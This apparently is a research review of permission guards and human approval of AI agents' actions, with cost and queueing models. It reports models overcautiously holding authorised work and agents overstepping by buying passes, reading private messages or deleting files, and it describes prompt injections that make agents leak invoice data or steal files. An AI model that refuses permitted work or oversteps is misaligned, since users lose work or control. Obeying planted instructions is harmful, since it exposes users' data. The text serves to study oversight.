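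Plotting risk against coverage gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means a better ranking. Turan's guard had an area of 0.374. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, so over the full range of coverage a random ranking would have an area of about 0.66 and a perfect one about 0.30. The guard therefore ranked most safe actions below most dangerous ones. But almost every safe action scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring dangerous one, so avoiding every miss meant escalating nearly everything. With a cut-off of 35, the guard would have escalated only 26% of the safe actions but missed some dangerous ones. A stronger language model reduced the area only slightly, to 0.351.

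### Looking risky and being unauthorised

A guard may also react to how dangerous an action looks instead of checking whether the user authorised it. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varied apparent danger and authorisation independently across versions of the same task. The study tested agents deciding for themselves rather than guards, but many guards run on the same kinds of model.

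GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. Some of those failures may have been ordinary mistakes, but a comparison of two versions of Qwen3.8-27B suggests that caution explains many of them. The original version completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%. However, the uncensored version was safe on only 66.4% of the routine-looking unauthorised tasks, compared with 97.4% for the original. Reducing the model's caution changed its behaviour on both kinds of task without making it better at distinguishing authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

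*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) found that models were similarly overcautious when judging a proposed action. The benchmark has 106 workplace decisions, each with evidence meant to settle whether the agent may proceed. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones. In one scenario, all 30 combinations held an agent's proposal to raise a customer's credit limit, even though signed checks had confirmed that the decision was fair.

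Thirteen scenarios resembled well-known incidents but reversed the evidence so that the action was acceptable. The models were right on 98.5% of the original incidents and 63.8% of the reversed ones. This gap only weakly suggests that the models reacted to the resemblance and overlooked the evidence, because it shrank to about four points when Serdar and Mertayak used labels from three independent raters instead of their own. The wider pattern remained with the independent labels, and wrongful holds rose to 41.1%.

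These results seem to conflict with AmPermBench, where Claude Code's auto mode had far more misses than false alarms, but the cases differ. In *SteerBench-Work*, many authorised actions looked alarming, and the model had evidence that they were authorised. In AmPermBench, deleting a single named branch looked routine, and the guard had no information about who owned it. A guard that reacts mainly to how actions look would make both kinds of mistake, filling the review queue with authorised actions that look alarming and allowing unauthorised ones that look routine. GPT-5.5's success with routine-looking tasks doesn't quite fit this explanation, although the model could gather evidence about permission as it worked.

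High agreement with human labels doesn't show that a guard has avoided this problem. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, including 48 pairs that differ in only one feature. In one pair, an agent either moves an unwanted image to the Trash or deletes it permanently. Pochampally also tested a crude rule that looked for certain words and phrases. It agreed with the human labels more often than eight of the ten models tested, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. A guard can therefore score well and still give the same decision when an action becomes irreversible. For this reason, Safety Sentry's results with and without user profiles are stronger evidence of context-sensitive judgement than its 91.0% accuracy, because only the information about consent changed between them.

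A model's decision to act can also depend on how the developer words the question. Across equivalent wordings, the rate at which one model chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points, though Claude Opus 4.8's varied by only 4.2. Every model also asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging, but in only 4.2% when carrying out the task. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but the drop is a reason to have a separate guard judge the action instead of relying on the agent to stop and ask.

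### When people disagree

All these tests need labels for the correct decision, and people don't always agree on one. Turan set the labels for the 125 actions alone, then had a language model label them in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. To compare the results, Turan used *Fleiss' kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

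κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three simulated reviewers scored 0.52 for agreement, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time.

Turan instructed the simulated reviewers to have different attitudes to risk, so their disagreement partly reflects those instructions. But Pochampally found similar disagreement among three computer science students. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure with the same maximum, was 0.54 for whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 for which of four responses it should give. They split two to one on 70 of the 156 scenarios and had no majority on another seven. Serdar and Mertayak's three human raters agreed more, with a kappa of 0.69.

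People agree much more about what a tool does. Yan's three annotators had agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.89 when they labelled the tools' actions, the sensitivity of the data and the effects on others. The comparison is rough because the studies used different material, but much of the disagreement seems to be about how much freedom to give an agent, which is partly a matter of preference.

A more accurate guard can't remove that kind of disagreement. When Pochampally changed a request so that it no longer asked for the proposed action, the share of students' votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, while every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points. The models treated an unrequested action as almost always off limits, but the students often thought it was a reasonable way to help.

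An operator can settle many such cases with a written policy. In another part of Pochampally's study, three models scored between 97.3% and 100% at applying explicit rules about when to act and when to ask.

### Uncertainty that only the user can remove

The request to "clean up old branches" can be uncertain because the guard is limited, because people disagree about policy, or because a fact about consent is missing. Each cause needs a different response.

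The guard might not recognise that an unusual Git command deletes a branch, or it might give different verdicts on repeated checks of the command. Using a better model or checking the server's records could fix this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* likewise recommends retrieving information or deferring to someone else when a model lacks a fact it needs.

Two team leads might both understand a command that deletes six-month-old branches and still disagree about whether an agent should run it without asking. If the guard holds each deletion for review, the result depends on who reviews it. With a team rule, the guard could treat every such deletion the same way without a reviewer.

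Only the user knows whether "clean up old branches" covers those on the server, but a guard can still be confident about the answer. If 95% of users who type those words mean the server's branches as well, a well-calibrated guard should be 95% confident that the user consents. Repeated checks and different reviewers might all reach the same answer. But at M = 100 and H = 2, a 5% chance of an unauthorised deletion is enough to justify a hold.

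A guard that looks only for low confidence will therefore miss some of the cases where asking is most useful. It should also check whether its verdict depends on something the user hasn't said. Chen and colleagues' patterns for asking include this check. Pochampally also separates a request for permission, such as "May I permanently delete this file?", from a request for a fact, such as which of two files the user means. A simple "yes" is enough to answer the request for permission but not the request for a fact.

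The guard has to repeat this check as the agent works, because some reasons to stop appear only once the agent starts using its tools (*AgentAbstain*, 2026).

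## Do people judge held actions better than software does?

The arguments for holding an action assume a good reviewer, who is rational in the off-switch game and always right in the two-threshold rule. In 2026, several teams tested people on agents' requests, and they approved many actions they should have refused. How far the results apply to holds depends on what the people saw, how many requests they faced and whose work it was.

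### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

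The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human review is most useful when it catches what the software misses. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

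The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving from their own work. They may also have seen little reason to protect a test environment that contained nothing of theirs.

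The experiment measured only what happened to dangerous commands, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate in Anthropic's earlier tests suggests that it wasn't blocking everything. A more serious limit is that the testers answered a long series of prompts, all routine except for one bad command, so the experiment tested asking people about nearly every action. An operator who held only uncertain actions would send people far fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve a refusal.

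Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed in an August 2026 blog post that asking people to confirm every few steps won't make agents safe. But he pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden instructions. He described a software package whose documentation tells the agent to fetch files with a second tool before running the tests. The second tool steals data, and he couldn't see how auto mode would stop it. A person who saw only the command would also have difficulty recognizing the threat.

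### What users approve in real sessions

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether they review carefully, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic compares it with users' responses to the plans the agent presents before starting work, which they reject 39% of the time.

The contrast suggests that people do read some requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and why, and the user knows best whether that is what they wanted. To judge a command, the user has to predict its technical effect, often in the middle of other work. But the two rejection rates don't measure accuracy. A plan contains many choices, so a user could reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

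Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded each session on the harm and consent scales described earlier. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity.

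This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety system flags each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a production system may approve actions by hand because the work is dangerous, as Anthropic recommends, and this would raise the figure for manual approval even if such users reviewed well. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

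### Yan's simulated day

A person's main advantage over software should be judging whether an action fits what the user wanted. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions as it sorted an inbox, got the user to the airport and finished planning a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

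Yan divided the participants into three groups:

- *Approve everything*: the participant allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
- *Model filter*: Claude Sonnet 5 let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant.
- *Standing rules*: the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The system then applied those rules.

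| | Approve everything | Model filter | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, although only the difference from the approve-everything group remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and the protection depended largely on their answers. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran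 automatically.

The model filter is the closest of the three to holding uncertain actions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each action once, in advance, so everyone in the group faced the same ten held actions. These were all seven overreaching actions and three necessary ones: moving an obvious advertisement to the Trash, booking a $35 ride to the airport, and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Overreaching actions therefore ran only if a participant approved them. Participants approved 142 of the 308 requests for overreaching actions, or 46%.

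If the guard had blocked all ten actions instead of holding them, it would have stopped all seven overreaching ones, but the agent would have completed only eight of the 11 necessary actions unless it found another way to do the rest. With holds, participants stopped an average of 3.8 overreaching actions and completed 10.7 necessary ones. Holding therefore allowed 2.7 more necessary actions per person than blocking would have, but it also allowed 3.2 more overreaching ones and interrupted each person ten times.

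Which result is better depends on the actions. Missing the ride could mean missing the flight, whereas an unnecessary phone call to the airport does little harm. A public post announcing that the user is away from home is more serious, and participants in the model-filter group approved it 30% of the time. Deny-and-continue might avoid some of the losses from blocking, but if the blocked agent then asked the user whether to buy the lounge pass, the user would face the same question and might well give the same answer.

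These approvals may not all be mistakes. Yan classed an action as overreaching when the assigned task didn't call for it, but some participants may have liked the suggestion. If users decide what their agent may do, approving a lounge pass authorises it. In the model-filter group, 84% approved the call to the airport.

The participants' earlier answers suggest that at least some approvals were careless. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone whether an assistant should take similar actions automatically, ask first or never take them. Participants in the standing-rules group later approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had said an assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but the group spent only about nine seconds on each decision on average.

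The day was also imaginary, so nobody's money or messages were at risk, and participants had to infer what the user they were playing wanted. Real users would know what they wanted, which should help them, and would have more to lose. But they would face requests for months instead of 11 minutes. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an operator who relied on user satisfaction wouldn't have noticed how much got through.

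### What developers say about their approvals

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built Caper, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or outside services.

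Developers' care in reviewing code made little difference to how closely they reviewed actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that code gives a reviewer something concrete to inspect, whereas a reviewer handling an approval request has to predict an effect that may never appear in the code. Consistent with this, developers who inspected line-by-line summaries of changes were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without close review.

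Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, since experienced users may be watching the agent's output and interrupting it when something looks wrong, as 57% of the developers said they did.

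When developers do step in, it is usually because the agent is not doing what they wanted. Sixty-five per cent had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. More than half wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. These findings fit the high rejection rate for plans, and they give some support for holding actions when the user's wishes are unclear rather than when a command looks dangerous.

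Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. That is probably an underestimate, because people don't always notice their habits changing.

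About 77% of these practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If that is accurate, a short queue of risky or surprising actions should get closer attention than a stream of routine prompts. But such a queue wouldn't help with an action that looks ordinary, such as deleting a single branch that turns out to be a colleague's.

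Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as preferences. Some tools learn from a user's past decisions which actions to allow automatically. If a user has approved fifty deletions without reading them because they were tired, such a tool would permanently allow deletions without asking.

Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible. The surveys show how common light review is, but not how many harmful actions it lets through.

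### Fatigue or earned trust?

If an agent's work is reliably good, a sensible reviewer will check it less. Declining scrutiny is a failure only if reviewers relax faster than the agent's record justifies.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined this using finished pull requests instead of held actions. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

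Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because reviewers also put less effort into each review. From the first tenth of a person's reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The typical time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog, although the figure includes time when nobody was looking at the code.

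Reviewers would also comment less and approve more often if the agents had earned their trust, because they would find less to criticise. The link between approvals and comments therefore doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The companies behind the agents updated them during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality.

The study checked some other explanations for the rise in approval. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller. Approval also rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, which counts against the idea that newer versions of the agents explain the rise. But a person who works with an agent for months may also learn to give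 it clearer tasks and better instructions, which would improve the code they receive.

The rise therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Tracking later defects in the approved code could settle the question, since defects should become more common if reviewers are tired, and stay level or become rarer if the trust is earned. In either case, these reviewers were far from approving everything. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, they approved only 42%, compared with 97% for permission prompts in Claude Code, although many of the reviews that weren't approvals were comments rather than rejections.

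### What the reviewer can see

Some of the bad decisions may come from poor information rather than poor attention. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using cases in which the request can look harmless. In one, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the user forbade and how the agent made the file.

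Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
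| The same facts, with a statement of the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information more than halved unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. The last step, organising those facts around the action's effect, may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, it may also have had no effect. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved seven of 30 with each of the last two displays.

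With the best display, however, decisions took about twice as long as with the short description, and people refused 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that supplied the facts for the best display. It records what the agent does, tracks which files came from which data, and compares the result with the user's limits. Used as a guard, it caught 107 of 120 violations (89%) and raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. People with the best display caught 76% of violations and refused 14% of legitimate requests. The software and the people didn't judge the same cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that once the relevant facts are recorded, software can apply them at least as well as an untrained person.

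When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record, the software's catch rate on violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%. The software can report that it lacks the evidence to decide, and the researchers suggest sending those cases to a person with a statement of what is missing. If the reviewer can supply that evidence, this is more promising than asking them for a second opinion on facts the software already has.

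More information can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when reading a list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the best display than with the plain log.

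People also notice some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a visible failure and sometimes a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling highly confident. They missed them because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence they found.

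Ambiguous actions are more like silent defects. A command that deletes the wrong branch runs without an error and looks just like one that deletes the right branch, so a reviewer who waits for something to look wrong will approve both. For the request to "clean up old branches", a useful prompt would therefore show who last worked on each branch, whether the team has merged it, and whether anyone could restore it.

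### The cost rule with an imperfect reviewer

The earlier calculation can now include the reviewer's mistakes. Let r be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches. Assume for the moment that reviewers never refuse an action the user wanted. A hold then has an expected cost of:

H + (1 − r)pM

The extra term is the expected loss from harmful actions that the reviewer approves. Holding is better than allowing when p is above H/(rM), and better than blocking when p is below (B − H)/(B + (1 − r)M).

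Yan's approve-everything group caught about 60% of harmful actions. With M = 100, B = 10 and H = 2, a perfect reviewer makes an action worth holding when its probability of harm is between 0.02 and 0.8. A 60% catch rate narrows that range to about 0.033–0.16, with most of the loss at the upper end. For example, an action with a 50% chance of being harmful is worth holding for a perfect reviewer, but the guard should block it if the reviewer misses 40% of harmful actions.

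At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the band disappears, and the guard should decide as if there were no reviewer.

The band exists only if r is greater than H/M + H/B. With these values, the reviewer must catch more than 22% of harmful actions, so even the testers' 17% at the start of a session would be too low. Raising M barely lowers this requirement, because the guard can block a dangerous action instead of holding it, but raising B lowers it a lot. If blocking would ruin a long task, so that B is 50, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% is still worth consulting when p is between about 0.15 and 0.35. Weak review is therefore most useful when the agent has no other way to do the job.

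The assumption that reviewers never refuse wanted actions is false, though not badly so. In Yan's approve-everything group, participants refused about 6% of the necessary actions. In the model-filter group, they refused about 11% of the three that the model held. If s is the share of wanted actions that the reviewer refuses, a hold also costs s(1 − p)B. The band then becomes:

| Reviewer | Catches (r) | Wrongly refuses (s) | Hold when p is between |
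|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.02 and 0.80 |
| Yan's model-filter group | 54% | 11% | 0.06 and 0.12 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | 8% | 0.06 and 0.11 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 76% | 14% | 0.04 and 0.20 |
| Anthropic's testers | 14% | unknown | no holds |

These rates come from different people and different actions, so the rows show how sensitive the rule is but don't rank the methods. The rows also all use an H of 2, even though the best display took twice as long to read as the short description. If H were 4 for that display, its band would run from about 0.07 to 0.14, still slightly wider than the short description's band with H at 2.

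For the branch deletion on the bare server, where p was 0.3, blocking had an expected loss of 7. Holding is better only if the user catches more than five in six of the harmful deletions. Users may realistically catch that many when the question is whether they meant the server's branches, but are much less likely to when it is whether a colleague still needs one of them.

Always requiring approval for irreversible actions can still be worthwhile with a much worse reviewer, as long as the operator isn't willing to block those actions outright. With M at 100,000, holding an action is better than allowing it once the probability of harm passes 1 in 50,000 for a perfect reviewer, or about 1 in 6,800 for one who catches 13.6% of harmful actions. An inattentive reviewer is a poor safeguard, but is still better than none when the loss would be that large, as it might be for a company's only copy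 of its records.

The calculation treats r as fixed, but the decline in Anthropic's long sessions suggests that r falls as a reviewer sees more requests. If so, the number of actions a guard holds affects how well the reviewer judges each one.

### Reviewers with time, context and few cases

None of these experiments tested the reviewer that supporters of holding usually have in mind: someone trained for the job, with enough time and the relevant facts, who sees a few doubtful cases a day and is responsible for the result. Anthropic's testers were professionals, but they received a stream of prompts in an environment that wasn't theirs. Yan's participants had short descriptions and no expertise. Hossain and colleagues' participants had better information but were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media.

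The share of harmful actions in these studies also differed from that in a good review queue. If a reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions, the guard should hold actions whose chance of harm is between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 6. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were malicious, and in Yan's model-filter group, seven of the ten held actions were overreaching. People may be more alert when bad requests are that common, or may refuse too much, so neither extreme shows how well they would judge a queue with a share of harmful actions in between.

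AI companies do employ people to review selected cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of internal agents' work each week, and that staff read about 50 of them. These reviewers see few cases and presumably know the systems well. But they read about actions that have already happened, after other models have filtered and summarised the records, so their work isn't a test of holding actions for review either.

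An operator can measure its own reviewers instead of relying on these figures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known-bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Thirty planted requests would give only a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 18, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, but even 40% is well above the 22% at which holding starts to be worthwhile in the example.

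## What waiting and workload cost

The calculations so far have treated H, the loss from a hold, as fixed, but H depends on how many actions the guard holds. A hold does little harm when the reviewer is free, and much more when twenty other actions are already waiting.

### Why delay grows faster than volume

Suppose one reviewer can decide 20 held actions an hour, spending three minutes on each on average. If actions arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time from hold to decision, in hours, is:

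1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both hourly rates. With a capacity of 20, the formula gives:

| Arrivals an hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number on hold | Total waiting added by each extra hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 4 | 75 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 19 | 20 hours |

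When arrivals rise from 16 to 19 an hour, an increase of less than a fifth, the delay quadruples. This is because requests come in clusters and the reviewer can't work ahead during quiet spells. At 10 arrivals an hour, the reviewer has 30 spare minutes to clear a cluster. At 19, the reviewer has only three, so one cluster is still causing delays when the next arrives. At 20 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

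The last column includes the delay that holding one more action causes for the others. At 19 arrivals an hour, the extra action waits about an hour but adds 20 hours of waiting in total. An operator who looks only at how long a typical action waits will badly underestimate the delay from holding one more.

A small change to the guard can move a team from one row to the next. If 20 agents each propose 100 actions an hour, escalating 0.8% of them produces 16 holds an hour and escalating 0.95% produces 19. Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At 50 tasks an hour, our reviewer would take under 12 minutes on average to return a decision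 for the first system and two and a half hours for the second.

The formula assumes that new requests keep arriving no matter how many are waiting. If each agent stops work when the guard holds one of its actions, the queue can't grow forever, but the agents spend more of their time idle. With an escalation rate of 2%, each of the 20 agents would need a review after every half hour of work. Twenty reviews an hour can keep only ten agents working, so on average at least half of the 20 would be waiting.

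Variation in the length of reviews also matters. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, s is the average length of a review, and c² measures how much review lengths vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). When review lengths vary randomly, as in the table, c² is 1, and adding s gives the simpler formula above.

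At 16 arrivals an hour, the average time to a decision would fall from 15 minutes to 9 if every review took exactly three minutes. It would rise to about 22 minutes if 19 in 20 reviews took two minutes and the rest took 22, even though the average review would still take three minutes. A few actions that need a long investigation can therefore delay many that need a five-second answer.

These averages also assume that the reviewer is always at work and that actions arrive at a steady rate. If 30 actions an hour arrive for two hours, a reviewer who started with an empty queue ends up about 20 behind. If 16 an hour arrive after that, the reviewer needs another five hours to catch up. An action held at ten in the evening usually waits until morning, even if the queue is short.

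### What a waiting agent loses

A short delay is often acceptable. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and another 17% had no set limit. Only five of the 20 cases it studied through interviews needed an immediate response, including agents that spoke with people by voice. Most worked in the background on jobs that would have taken a person much longer, such as preparing requests for insurance approval. A six-minute wait would do little harm to such a job, but a wait until morning might remove most of the benefit.

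Delays also add up when one action depends on another. An agent that needs five approvals in sequence waits 75 minutes if each takes 15 minutes, and five hours if each takes an hour.

While the agent waits, the facts behind its request can change. Suppose an agent asks to delete several branches, and colleagues add work to one of them at random times, about once every four hours on average. The chance that this happens before the reviewer decides is about 2% for a six-minute wait and 22% for an hour's wait. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that GitHub's branch protection ties an approval to the exact code change but not to the evidence the reviewer saw. The reason for approving a change can therefore disappear even though the change itself stays the same.

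A paused agent can also use up computing capacity. A server can keep data about the text a model has already processed so that the model needn't process it again, but this data takes up memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. In tests by Choi and Joshi (2026), reported in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, keeping this data in GPU memory for 72 paused agents reduced the rate at which a busy server completed other requests by 41%. If the server discarded the data, a resumed agent took about 0.7 seconds to start responding instead of 0.07.

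After a half-hour wait, an extra 0.6 seconds hardly matters. Choi and Joshi therefore recommend moving the data out of GPU memory as soon as the agent pauses, and they study how long to keep a copy in the server's ordinary memory. They simulated the waiting times. Their typical paused agent had only about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to reprocess, because the server could reuse its data on the instructions that the agent shared with others. A coding agent several hours into a run could have far more. Even so, the computing capacity that holds use seems a minor objection compared with the delay to the work.

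An agent loses much less if it can do something else while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack a fact they need and share one person they can ask. At each step, an agent can search existing records for the fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person. It can keep working or searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

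In this model, each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so at some point it is better to ask than to search again. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records show who owns a branch and, if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding the owner. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%.

An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask earlier, because it can keep working while the person answers. For example, an agent cleaning up branches could ask about the doubtful ones at the start and, while it waits, delete the local branches that the team has already merged. But each question may delay the answer to another agent's question. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each agent separately is always best.

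The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. In the model, the person's answers are always right and the system has the true probability that a search will succeed. Agents in real use would have to estimate that probability, so the gain might be smaller.

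### Holding less when the queue is long

Content moderators have a similar problem, because far more posts arrive than people can review. Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm called BACID, which sends a post to a person only if the error that review could avoid outweighs the congestion that the post would add. The rule is to send the post if:

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period from the better automatic decision (keeping or removing the post), and ℓ is the number of periods in which the post will attract views. Their product is the loss that an immediate, correct review would avoid. Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a weight that determines how long the queue may grow.

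The corresponding loss for an agent's action is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)B. For the branch deletion on the bare server, that was 7. With a weight of 1, the guard would hold the deletion if no more than seven similar actions were waiting. It would hold an action with an avoidable loss of 3 only if no more than three were waiting.

Lykouris and Weng show with a simple example why fixed thresholds fail. One post arrives in every period, and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average, so they can review at most about half the posts. Because all the posts look alike to the software, a fixed threshold sends either none or all of them for review. Sending none leaves the reviewers idle while the software makes avoidable errors, and sending all makes the queue grow until most reviews come too late to matter. BACID sends posts until the queue reaches its limit, then decides automatically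 until the queue is shorter.

In a simulation where reviewing capacity fell by more than three quarters for a fifth of the time, BACID stayed close to the best result the capacity allowed. Five other rules did much worse, including one that adjusted to staffing and the expected number of posts but did not account for the actual queue.

While a post waits for review, it stays up or down according to the software's first decision, so delay prolongs any error. An agent's held action has no effect while it waits, so delay prevents harm but also stops useful work. An operator could use the same kind of rule for agents but would have to work out the loss from delay separately.

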